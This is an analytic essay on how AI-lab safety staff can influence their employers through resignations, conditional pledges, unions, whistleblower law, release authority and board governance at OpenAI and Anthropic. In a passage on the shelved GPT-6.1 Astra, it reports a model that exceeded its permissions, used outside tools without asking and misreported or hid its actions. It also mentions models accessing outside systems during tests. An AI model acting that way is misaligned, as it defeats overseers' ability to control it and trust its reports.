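Two more meta-analyses appeared in the same year. One, *Causes and Consequences of Collective Turnover* (Heavey, Holwerda and Hausknecht, 2013), drew on 82 studies. The three reviews overlapped little, and more than 90 papers appeared in only one of them. Hancock, Allen and Soelberg (2017) therefore merged and extended the reviews in *Collective turnover*, using 2,149 results from 159 studies. They again found that companies with more turnover performed worse, and that the link was stronger when managers were among those leaving.

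It matters who leaves. *Another Look at The Relationship Between Performance and Voluntary Turnover* (1994), a meta-analysis of 55 studies, found that weaker performers were more likely to quit. It also found some support for a U-shape, in which the best performers leave more often than average ones. A company's turnover figure therefore mixes people it is glad to lose with people it wants to keep, which may be one reason the average link is so weak. That average is a poor guide to the effect of losing a research head or a whole executive team.

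The evidence on whether losses grow faster than the number of leavers is harder to interpret. Hancock and colleagues found signs that the relationship between turnover and performance is curved, but the curve could take several shapes. Losses could rise more steeply as more people leave, as they do in the loss curve L(n) in the bargaining condition. They could level off, because a company that is always losing people gets used to replacing them. Or a little turnover could help, by removing poor performers, before more of it does harm. Only the first shape gives a mass threat extra force for each additional person who joins it.

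These studies compare ordinary rates of turnover, usually over a year. None covers anything like 97% of a workforce leaving in a week, so the argument that such an exit would be disastrous depends on reasoning about how companies work, not on data. The low correlation is more relevant to the 2024 departures. Fourteen people leaving a company of OpenAI's size over eight months is within the range these studies cover, so its managers had little reason to expect a visible effect on revenue.

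Hancock and colleagues also found that departures make further departures more likely, which gives some support to Granovetter's threshold model.

### What carries over to AI companies

Studies of director resignations apply best to safety researchers' resignations where they concern publicity. A director who resigns in protest usually warns shareholders that their money is at risk, and shareholders can sell, sue or vote against the board. A safety researcher often warns of harm to the public, which investors may not have to pay for, and the officials who might act on the warning move more slowly than stock markets.

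Directors who resign also start from a stronger position than employees or advisers. In the conflict cases Dewally and Peck studied, an average of 24% of the board resigned together. The same share of OpenAI's staff in November 2023 would have been nearly 190 people. And those directors belonged to the body that made the decisions, unlike Leike's team or the advisers who left Axon's ethics board.

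The turnover research applies less well to safety resignations, because profit and customer service are poor measures of what safety staff want to change. A resignation could lead a company to lengthen a safety test without affecting its revenue, or cost it a great deal of money without making it more careful. A near-zero effect on performance suggests that scattered departures will put little financial pressure on managers, but it doesn't show whether the people who left had been preventing mistakes.

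None of these studies compares departures meant to make an organisation more cautious with departures meant to keep its business running. Weisband and Franck put liberals and conservatives in one group, and Dewally and Peck's directors mostly left over accounts, management or poor results. The research therefore supports only the conclusions that public protest is rare and that a few ordinary departures seldom hurt a company much. It can't show whether organisations resist caution more than other demands of the same size and cost.

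### A study that could settle it

A better study would count disputes instead of resignations. Researchers would collect cases in which staff asked an organisation to change a decision, including petitions, private threats and demands that management granted before anybody left. News archives would miss most disputes that stayed private, so researchers would also need confidential interviews with directors and personnel managers.

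For each dispute, researchers would record the seven features that affect a threat's force and whether the staff wanted caution or continuity. People who did not know the outcome would estimate what the organisation stood to lose by conceding and by refusing, using only documents from before the decision so that hindsight could not bias their estimates. The researchers would then measure whether the decision changed within, say, a year.

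The researchers should then analyse the data with and without controlling for how much management would have to give up to meet the staff's demands. The analysis without this control would show whether cautious staff lose more often in practice. Adding it would show whether they still lose more often than other staff when their demands require no more of management. If the gap disappeared with the control, cautious staff would be losing because of how much they ask management to give up, rather than because management is hostile to caution.

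This would take far more cases than the ten compared earlier. If staff won 40% of disputes over continuity and 20% of those over caution, researchers would need about 80 disputes of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Adjusting for size, management support and the other features would require more. AI companies may not have had that many disputes, so the sample would have to include other industries where caution is expensive, such as aviation and medicine.

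Even a large sample couldn't fully show whether better outside options help staff win disputes, because staff choose which disputes to start. A change in the law could provide a better test. If one state stopped employers from enforcing contracts that ban staff from joining a competitor, its workers would gain a better outside option for reasons unrelated to any particular dispute. Researchers could then compare the change in how often staff won there with the change in states that kept the old rules.

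An experiment could test whether what staff demand affects how directors respond. Experienced directors would read about an imaginary staff revolt. Half of them, chosen at random, would read that the staff wanted a product delayed, and the other half that the staff wanted a dismissed executive back. The number of staff involved, their next employer and what the company would lose by conceding would be the same in both versions. Directors don't always do what they say they would when a real company is at stake, but if they were clearly less willing to concede to the delay, that would be the first direct evidence of a bias against caution.

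## What safety staff can do besides resigning one by one

Nobody has run such a study or experiment, so safety staff who think their company is being reckless have to choose a course on weaker evidence. They can stay and argue, leave quietly, leave publicly, threaten together to leave or stop work, or try to gain formal authority over what the company releases. The bargaining condition, (p − q) × L(n) > C, offers a way to compare these choices. (Here p is the chance that staff go if refused, and q the chance that they go anyway.)

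Leaving gives safety staff no bargaining power by itself, and leaving quietly is least effective because managers may never learn what would have kept the person. A public departure can at least help colleagues who remain or bring in officials. Staff who stay and argue must rely on persuasion, unless managers suspect they might leave. A joint threat to leave raises both p and n. Formal authority requires no threat. If a model can't go on sale until the safety team approves it, managers who want to release it without that approval have to overrule the team.

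### The case for staying and the case for leaving

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety staff whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026, have made a good case for staying. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, they wrote that safety staff "see risks before anyone else" and called researchers inside OpenAI "a frontline defense against things going wrong". They urged their former colleagues to keep holding the company to its mission, and asked nobody to resign. When OpenAI asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI, to investigate the Hugging Face attack, Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company, a job he couldn't have done from outside.

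Some researchers who fear human extinction also stay because they think their own work isn't the dangerous part, or that the benefits of AGI outweigh the risks. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a 2026 proposal for joint action, takes these explanations from an essay by Daniel Eth.

The same proposal also gives a reason to stop work. If the people who know the technology best keep building it, the public may reasonably conclude that it isn't very dangerous. In that case, staying does some harm even if the researcher wins a few arguments. Some safety advocates go further and say that AI companies have repeatedly attracted cautious researchers by promising to be careful and then broken those promises, so the researchers end up lending their skills and reputations to what they joined to prevent.

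The proposal was inspired by biologists who pioneered research towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, and then agreed to stop because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe. But they had no product close to sale and no employer racing a rival to build one, so they gave up much less by stopping than an AI researcher would.

Whether it is better to stay or leave probably depends on the job. Someone who makes models more capable, as Coxon did at Anthropic, slows the work a little by leaving. Someone who tests models or investigates accidents removes a check on the company by leaving, and has less reason to go while managers still act on the findings.

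### The October 2026 dismissals

Staying and arguing also has risks. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. OpenAI said at the time that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). The three published their letter a week later, and OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no specifics and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face attack.

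Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. OpenAI told Wang the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and its IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She clicked on a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

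Balesni was working with people at other companies on joint commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's written reasoning well enough to catch it planning something harmful. Korbak and colleagues say he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". All three deny leaking to The Information for a September article about a less monitorable design.

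The two sides mainly disagree about whether the rules forbade what happened. The researchers acknowledge the contacts with outsiders and the opened email. They say OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while they worked on it, but OpenAI says its policies were clear. Outsiders can't settle this without the company's evidence. Both explanations could also be partly true, since managers who find someone's safety work inconvenient may enforce a rule they would otherwise ignore.

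The dismissals could discourage other staff whichever side is right. Employees who don't know why the three were dismissed will probably avoid anything similar to what they did, including contact with outside evaluators. OpenAI's staff may also have lost two people likely to start any protest. Wang coined the term "pacing", which the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* took up, and Balesni was already organising across companies.

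Some of the letter's requests would be much harder for OpenAI to grant than others. Korbak and colleagues asked for clear written rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would be easy to adopt and to check. They asked the company to keep Altman's public promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They also asked OpenAI to stop any development that would make its models harder to monitor. If less monitorable designs turn out to be more capable, OpenAI would have to give up that capability, so a small group is unlikely to win this request by pressure alone.

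### What whistleblower law covers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has applied since January 2026 and is the American law written most directly for these employees. OpenAI (2026) lists it among the laws its governance framework addresses. The law protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to act on it. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

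The list of people staff may report to doesn't include journalists or private evaluators such as METR. The main protection also excludes most engineers who build models, because managing risk isn't their job, and it probably would have excluded Coxon. Those engineers can still rely on an older California law that protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be illegal, but much of what worries safety staff is legal.

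Staff at DeepMind in London have somewhat broader legal protection. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects any worker who reasonably believes that a disclosure is in the public interest and shows a likely danger to someone's health or safety, though the conditions for going to the press are stricter. In the United States, Anthropic's staff gained protection under a federal law when the company went public in November 2026. That law protects employees of listed companies who report that shareholders have been misled, which could include reports of false statements about safety.

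These laws make it less risky to tell an official what is happening. They don't give staff any say in what the company does next, and an employee who wins a retaliation case may wait years for the result.

### A pledge that takes effect only if enough people sign

Acting together would make retaliation harder, but somebody has to go first. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* tries to solve this with a conditional pledge, in which researchers promise to stop work on more capable models for at least K months if at least N employees of every leading lab promise the same. The plan has four steps:

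1. The organisers survey employees to find out what values of N and K they would accept, and what would stop them from signing.
2. They build a secure website where people sign with their real names and prove where they work. The names stay confidential.
3. They publish a running count for each lab without identifying the labs, for example 27 signatures at one and 98 at another.
4. Once every lab reaches N, they publish the names and the signatories stop work.

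Stopping could mean a holiday, unpaid leave or a walkout. It could also mean coming to work and refusing to do anything except safety research. The proposal's first list of labs is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

Granovetter's crowd of 100 shows why the condition helps. In the version where nobody has a threshold of 1, one person breaks a window and no one joins. Suppose instead that everyone can sign a pledge that takes effect at 50 signatures. The 50 people with thresholds below 50 can all sign, because each knows that at least 49 others will act too. Once the pledge takes effect, the other 50 join one after another, so all 100 take part, provided that people trust the count and keep their word.

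Requiring N signatures at every lab makes success much less likely. If each of the seven labs had an independent 70% chance of reaching N, all seven would reach it only about 8% of the time. Leaving out the two Chinese labs would raise this to 17%. The real chances are linked, since success at one lab would encourage staff at another, but a single lab falling short would still make the plan fail. Leaving labs out also has a drawback. One commenter on the proposal estimated that the trailing companies were only two to five months behind the leaders, in which case a year-long stoppage without them would mostly give them the lead.

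Confidentiality is difficult too. The organisers have to confirm that each signatory works at a lab without alerting the lab, and the proposal offers no risk-free way to check a work email address. Once signatories are verified, encryption might protect their names. Some systems for reporting sexual assault already keep each report locked until a set number of people have named the same attacker, and a pledge could keep its signatures locked until N people have signed.

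As drafted, the pledge takes effect when enough colleagues sign, whatever their employers do. No concession could prevent the stoppage, so the pledge isn't a threat. In the bargaining condition, q equals p, and the left side is zero. The author mainly wants to slow research for a while and get governments to pay attention, and a stoppage might do both. To gain leverage over the companies, signatories would have to add a condition for cancelling the stoppage, such as every lab agreeing to let outside evaluators test its models before release.

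A public count can also backfire if it stalls at a dozen, because managers learn they have little to fear. The author argues that even a failed pledge would help the case for regulation, by showing that researchers won't restrain the industry themselves. But officials could just as easily conclude that the people who know most about AI aren't very worried.

### A shared agreement to resign

Another proposal from 2026 would give staff a real threat by having them all sign the same promise to resign if the company crossed stated lines. Many researchers already have private red lines, and some tell their managers about them when they join. But when the company crosses one, a single employee's threat to quit changes nothing, and a promise to quit next time is harder to believe. Under the proposal, a third party would keep the names, tell the employer how many people had signed and perhaps rule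 on whether the company had crossed a line.

This raises both p and n, and q remains low because the employer can avoid the resignations by staying within the lines. A single text also matters, since a manager can't easily respond to hundreds of slightly different promises.

The red lines are the hardest part to write. Nobody will give up millions of dollars in unvested shares because a model behaved badly in one test, so a threat to resign over a mild red line isn't believable. If the line is severe enough to justify resigning, the company may cross it only when it is too late for resignations to matter. Vague wording leaves room for argument about whether the company has crossed the line, but precise wording lets it keep to the letter of the agreement while doing much the same thing another way. If the agreement bans releasing a model that fails a named test, the company could change the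 test or use the model only internally. An independent referee could decide whether a line had been crossed, but signatories would then have to trust the referee with their careers.

Unvested equity makes a threat to resign more expensive to carry out and less credible. In November 2023 Microsoft offered to compensate OpenAI's staff for what they would lose by leaving, but no employer has made a similar offer to a group leaving over safety concerns. A fund could cover part of the loss for a few dozen people, but hardly for several hundred.

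Visas are a separate problem for a large part of the workforce. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* cites an estimate that about two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States studied elsewhere. Some now have permanent residence or citizenship, but someone on an H-1B work visa has 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job. Research nonprofits are exempt from the annual cap on new H-1B visas, so they could sponsor some of these researchers. But they would have to provide genuine work, and few could afford to hire dozens of highly paid researchers in the same month.

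### What a union could bargain over

US law protects most private-sector staff who act together to improve their working conditions, with or without a union. If a majority choose a union, the employer must bargain with it over wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment". But the employer can decline to discuss business strategy or how the company is governed, and the timing of a model's release would almost certainly count as strategy. The law also gives supervisors no right to unionise, which could exclude some research leads.

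Under *NLRB v. Mackay Radio*, a 1938 Supreme Court case, an employer may hire permanent replacements for staff who strike over economic demands such as pay. Those strikers have a claim on later vacancies, but they can't reclaim their old jobs while the replacements hold them. People who strike over an employer's breach of labour law can. Striking to stop a model's release would be even riskier, because the law may not protect a strike that isn't about working conditions.

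The Mackay rule probably matters least for the people with the most leverage. A company that could replace 200 frontier researchers in a few weeks would have little reason to fear losing them. The rule is a greater danger to staff with common skills and to anyone whose visa depends on the job.

Matt Bruenig, an American labour lawyer, is more hopeful about a union. In October 2026 he disagreed with much of a pessimistic account of these limits that was circulating among AI safety researchers, and its author came to think a union was more feasible. One good legal reason for optimism is that leading a team doesn't by itself make someone a supervisor. The test is whether the person has real authority to hire, discipline or direct others using independent judgement. Union contracts can also deal with several of the obstacles to a joint threat by providing for severance pay, help with immigration,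 cash in place of shares, and shares that keep vesting during a strike.

A union contract can require just cause for dismissal, the protection most relevant to the October dismissals. OpenAI would then have had to give its reasons to an arbitrator, who could have reinstated the three researchers if the evidence was weak. A union probably couldn't negotiate over when to release a model, but it could make it much safer for staff to object to a release. The DeepMind union drive in London would face a similar limit under British law on what staff could formally negotiate.

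### How many people might join

Each of these plans needs many participants, and by late 2026 many more staff seemed worried than in 2024. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

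The report is based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, and "many" could mean fifty employees or a thousand. The one firmer number comes from Korbak and colleagues, who say that 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, about 13 times the 30 or so whom Kokotajlo counted as working on AGI safety before the 2024 departures. Signing required little sacrifice, but even if only one in ten of the signers would join a real threat, they would outnumber the Superalignment team at the time OpenAI dissolved it.

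Safety staff would still have to agree on a demand. A company could satisfy people who oppose a release by keeping the model for internal use, but this would do nothing for those who think training it is the main danger. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if that hurt the company. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. If the companies mean this, cautious staff may get part of what they want without a threat. But the statements could also make a threat harder to organise, because colleagues will want to wait and see whether the companies follow through.

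Waiting is risky if AI is taking over the researchers' work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing 300 researchers would cost a company $3 billion and meeting their demand would cost it $1 billion. Managers would yield if they put the chance of a walkout above one in three. If AI could cover half of the lost work, the loss would fall to $1.5 billion, and managers would yield only if they put the chance above two in three. If AI could cover 70% of it, the loss would be $900 million, and managers would refuse even if they were certain that all 300 would leave. The pledge's author thinks that labs still need their researchers but agrees that time may be running out for a walkout to have a major effect. Safety staff might keep their leverage longer than others, since a company that hands research to AI needs people who can tell whether the AI is doing what it should, but only if managers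 think such checks are necessary.

### Authority over releases

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model over safety concerns without any known threat by staff to resign. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company had planned to release the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026) traces the decision to concerns that researchers raised during internal testing.

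Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether the model stayed within its permissions, and the other whether it reported its own actions accurately. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model also used outside tools and services for things beyond its task without asking, and tried to hide what it had or hadn't done.

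Scrapping Astra 6.1 did OpenAI limited harm. It lost the chance to announce the model at its developer conference the next day, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. But OpenAI still had new products to sell, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before. It also planned to build later versions on the same base model, according to Jackson (2026) in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, so much of what it had already spent was not wasted.

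The test results gave Jain's team a measured failure tied to a decision that managers had to make by a certain date. The Superalignment team never had that in its dispute over computing power. Releasing the model anyway would have meant overruling the head of safety systems within weeks of the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation. That outside pressure may have helped, and OpenAI's leaders may have agreed with her from the start, so the case doesn't show that a release standard would hold against managers determined to sell.

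Similarly, a rival's refusal to wait didn't stop OpenAI from pausing in August. After an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal tests of its hacking abilities, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that Anthropic had insisted only days before that it had no need to slow down. But OpenAI gave up little time, since it restarted the run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the pause.

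Safety staff at OpenAI still don't have a veto. Under the framework the company adopted in 2025, its Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations to the company's leaders (AiNews). Another weak point is a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards" (Fortune, 2025), though the company said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed. OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August 2026, so these terms may not last.

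Jackson credits OpenAI for shelving the model but thinks it negligent to let any private company make such decisions, because each gains so much from having the best model on the market. Jackson wants governments to assess models before release. This is a fair objection to relying on company rules alone, but safety staff, who can't pass laws, can still ask their employer for better rules.

Staff who have some leverage as a group might do better to use it to gain authority over releases than to stop a single one. They could ask for a published pass mark, a named person who must approve each launch, and a rule that managers who overrule that person must tell the board in writing. These rules are easy to check, and they remain in force after the people who won them have left. They require little of the company until a valuable model fails to meet the pass mark. Managers can foresee that, so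 staff will probably find the rules easiest to win before any particular product depends on them.

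## What a mission-driven board can do when staff threaten to leave

Telling the board in writing that managers have overruled the safety team helps only if the board can act. OpenAI's directors had clear authority to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but within five days of doing so they had agreed to take him back.

### Legal power and practical power

A board can dismiss an executive, cancel a release or lock people out of the company's computers, but it can't make researchers stay. American courts don't order people to keep working for an employer, and California law voids most contracts that would stop employees from joining a competitor.

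A threat by staff to leave constrains a mission-driven board more than it constrains other boards, because a team that moves to a rival keeps building the technology where the directors have no say over it.

The bargaining condition shows what a board could change in advance. The board yields when p, the chance that staff leave, is greater than C/L, where C is what it loses by conceding and L is what it loses if they leave. The first row of the table repeats the earlier example of a mission board, and all the numbers in the table are invented.

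| Situation | L | C | Board yields if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive dismissed, whole team moves to a rival | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Same dismissal, but a successor and core researchers stay | 30 | 20 | 67% |
| Same dismissal, but the rival faces equally strict safety rules | 25 | 20 | 80% |
| One release blocked, whole team moves to a rival | 50 | 4 | 8% |

In the last row, a board that has only blocked a release should give in to a fairly weak threat, because it has little to lose by conceding. Narrow decisions are still safer, because hardly anyone would resign over a delayed product, so p should be close to zero.

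### Reasons the board can publish

Quartz (2026) reported that Altman testified the 2023 board gave him little justification beyond the claim that he had been less than forthcoming. Employees heard no more than that. According to Sarkari Forms, McCauley has since testified that Altman fostered a "culture of lying and culture of deceit". If the directors had published that accusation on the Friday they fired him, with two or three supporting documents, some employees would probably have waited before signing the letter threatening to leave.

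The directors had a respectable legal case for acting. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer questioned an expert on nonprofit governance named Schizer, who said that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is among a board's most important duties. Piedmont Exedra reports his view that a board may dismiss one who isn't advancing the mission. Schizer also said a board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and falsely saying that none was required. (He was assuming that Musk's side could prove its version of the facts.)

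Publishing the board's reasons can expose the people who supplied the evidence. In 2023, much of it came from Murati and Sutskever, who both still had to work with Altman if the dismissal failed. An accusation the board can't prove could also lead to a lawsuit and win sympathy for the executive. The directors could first hire a law firm to interview witnesses and prepare a short summary for the day of the announcement, but this takes weeks and makes a leak more likely. Even excellent reasons may not persuade employees who expect to lose millions of dollars.

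### A successor and a core of researchers

The 2023 board named an interim chief executive who, by that Sunday, was working to reverse its decision. Before acting, a board needs a successor who knows its reasons and has agreed to defend them in public. It also needs enough researchers and engineers to keep the systems running.

The directors can probably recruit a successor in secret but not a research team, because each additional person they approach might warn the chief executive. If each person has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one warning is 40% when the directors approach ten people and 79% when they approach 30.

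A board can arrange to retain key staff years before any dispute, as part of ordinary succession planning. The company could agree to pay them a bonus for staying six months after any change of chief executive. The chief executive would know about the agreement but would have trouble objecting to something so routine. The bonus would still have to compete with offers like Microsoft's in 2023.

OpenAI's nonprofit is far richer than it was in 2023. It reportedly held about 2% of the business then, but by September 2026 its stake was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), the coalition behind the 2025 open letter against the restructuring. However, most of that wealth is in OpenAI shares, which would lose value in a revolt, just when the board needed the money. A charity also can't simply give its assets to private individuals, so any payments would have to be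 reasonable compensation for work.

### Smaller steps than dismissal

A board can block a release or order an audit without removing the chief executive, so staff have no departing leader to follow. But the board then still depends on him. If directors can't believe what he tells them, they have little reason to trust the test results his managers report.

Blocking releases doesn't prevent harm from models a company uses only internally. The attack on Hugging Face, for instance, came from models under test, including an unreleased one. A board worried about such incidents needs authority over training and testing too.

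How much an audit can find depends on what the auditors are allowed to see. After the attack, OpenAI gave two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, data on a single week of the agents' activity, according to reporting cited in a letter to Altman from US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026). Blumenthal asked whether the company had refused the investigators anything they requested. A board that orders its own audit could set the terms of access, but it would need somebody on its side who knows what to ask for.

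Few AI companies seem to have prepared for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the policies often didn't make clear who had the final decision or a veto. The scores cover only written policies, so some companies may do more in practice. Still, many boards that wanted an audit quickly would have to bring in outsiders who had never seen the company's systems.

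### Direct contact with safety staff

Directors who talk regularly to safety staff hear about problems earlier, and during a revolt they can find out how likely staff are to leave. If most of the 747 signatories were reluctant to join Microsoft, a few trusted contacts among them might have told the 2023 board about that reluctance before it gave way.

Contacting directors can be risky for staff. Mikita Balesni had discussed his work with board members and senior executives, but OpenAI still dismissed him and two other safety employees. In their open letter, Korbak and colleagues also mention rumours about "a shared board-level memo" and say nobody at OpenAI raised it with them. Whatever happened, other employees may now hesitate to write to a director.

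A board could require managers to consult its safety committee before dismissing anyone who has reported a concern to it. Managers would dislike this, with some reason, because an employee who expected to be fired for poor work could file a report to protect himself. Directors also need to hear from more than one or two people, or they may act on an account that nobody has checked.

### Regulators and courts behind the decision

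Staff have less reason to threaten the board over a decision the government made. In June 2026, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners because the Trump administration asked it to, according to SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026). Staff would have achieved little by threatening to leave, since the directors could not withdraw the government's request and a rival with an equally powerful model might well receive a similar one.

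This works only if the same rules apply wherever staff might go. The attorneys general of Delaware and California have special authority over OpenAI because a charity controls it, but they would not have it over a team that moved to Microsoft. A federal law could cover both companies. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the US homeland security secretary order a model shut down after certain incidents, but it was still in committee in September 2026 (The Next Web, 2026). The European Union already requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most powerful models. It is unsettled whether that rule covers the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI says the main model behind it was never on the market.

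Relying on officials also makes a board dependent on their priorities. A government that fears losing a race to China could push directors to release a model they wanted to hold back.

### OpenAI's terms since October 2025

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose). Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, as can shareholders by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

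Investors would find it hard to use this power against the Foundation. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI. If all shares carry equal votes, the other shareholders would need about 90% of the votes outside the Foundation's hands, and could not succeed without Microsoft. (New share issues could change these figures.)

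The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises the conditions on which the two attorneys general agreed not to object to the deal. Besides the duty to consider only the mission in safety and security decisions, the conditions cover the Safety and Security Committee. The committee belongs to the Foundation's board, and its chair can't be a director of the company. It can require safeguards or stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

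OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) also requires the committee to have an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, secured by contract. The Foundation must give at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or a reduction in its right to appoint directors. Senior people from the company must be available to meet the attorney general's office quarterly. A San Francisco court decides disputes between the two sides about the terms.

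These terms would help somewhat in a revolt like the one in 2023, because directors could not surrender the Foundation's rights over a weekend. But the notice rule would also slow an emergency merger, like the one the 2023 board discussed with Anthropic. And it wouldn't stop staff from demanding that the directors resign, because directors can resign without changing the Foundation's rights.

The duty to consider only the mission would stop directors from giving in to protect investors' money, but they could still give in because they think the mission will suffer if the team leaves, which was the more powerful argument in 2023. The duty also might not apply to the dismissal of a chief executive, since it covers only safety and security, and WilmerHale concluded that the 2023 decision wasn't about product safety.

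Moving to Microsoft might also be easier now. Before the restructuring, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and *Not For Private Gain* says this exclusion is gone. But OpenAI now has thousands of employees, and hardly any company could absorb them all in a month, so the more serious danger is a few hundred key researchers leaving together.

There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested a delay to a model twice, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that it had met no pushback. His testimony weakens a criticism by Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) in October 2025 that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. But because nobody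 resisted these delays, they are weak evidence of what would happen if managers and staff fought one. Nobody has published when the two formally requested delays took place, how long they lasted or what they were for.

The committee could probably stop a single release for at least a few weeks despite staff opposition. It would have much more trouble stopping a product the company depended on for revenue, and so would the board if it tried to dismiss Altman again.

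It is unclear how much the committee knows. In an interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee's concerns extended beyond the danger of human extinction to "the entire swath of safety and security issues". Yet its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff. On 27 June 2026, more than two weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. In September, Blumenthal asked when the committee had learned of the breaches and whether OpenAI had ever rejected the committee's recommendations.

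Most Foundation directors also sit on the company's board, so they would have to act against a plan they had approved in their other role. Kolter was the only exception until September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee, with only an observer's seat at the company. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. His appointment appears to meet a requirement for a second separate director within a year of the restructuring.

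Christiano is only one member of the committee, but he brings expertise it badly needs and is unlikely to treat it as a formality. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk acceptable. If the committee ever stops an important model, he could explain the decision to researchers in their own terms.

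### Anthropic's trust and its founders' vote

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now elect a majority of the company's seven-person board. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust was to begin with one of five seats and later gain a majority. Anthropic describes the trust as an independent body of five trustees, with arrangements designed to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove directors.

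Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public described a second source of control. According to Fortune's account, the seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the trust's seats. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it does not bind shareholders and directors permanently, because the terms allow amendments.

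Both arrangements protect Anthropic against outside investors but do little to protect the board from its own staff. A shareholder who wanted faster releases could not vote out the trust's directors or outvote the founders.

If the trust's directors dismissed the chief executive, Dario Amodei, over the other founders' objections, they would have the legal right to appoint someone else, but the founders would probably lead any walkout. The founders would also keep their majority of the votes on most other matters for at least 90 days, whereas OpenAI's crisis lasted five. The directors would probably need those votes if they tried to rescue the company through a merger. The dismissal would therefore be at least as hard to sustain as Altman's was. The board would have a much better chance if the founders were divided.

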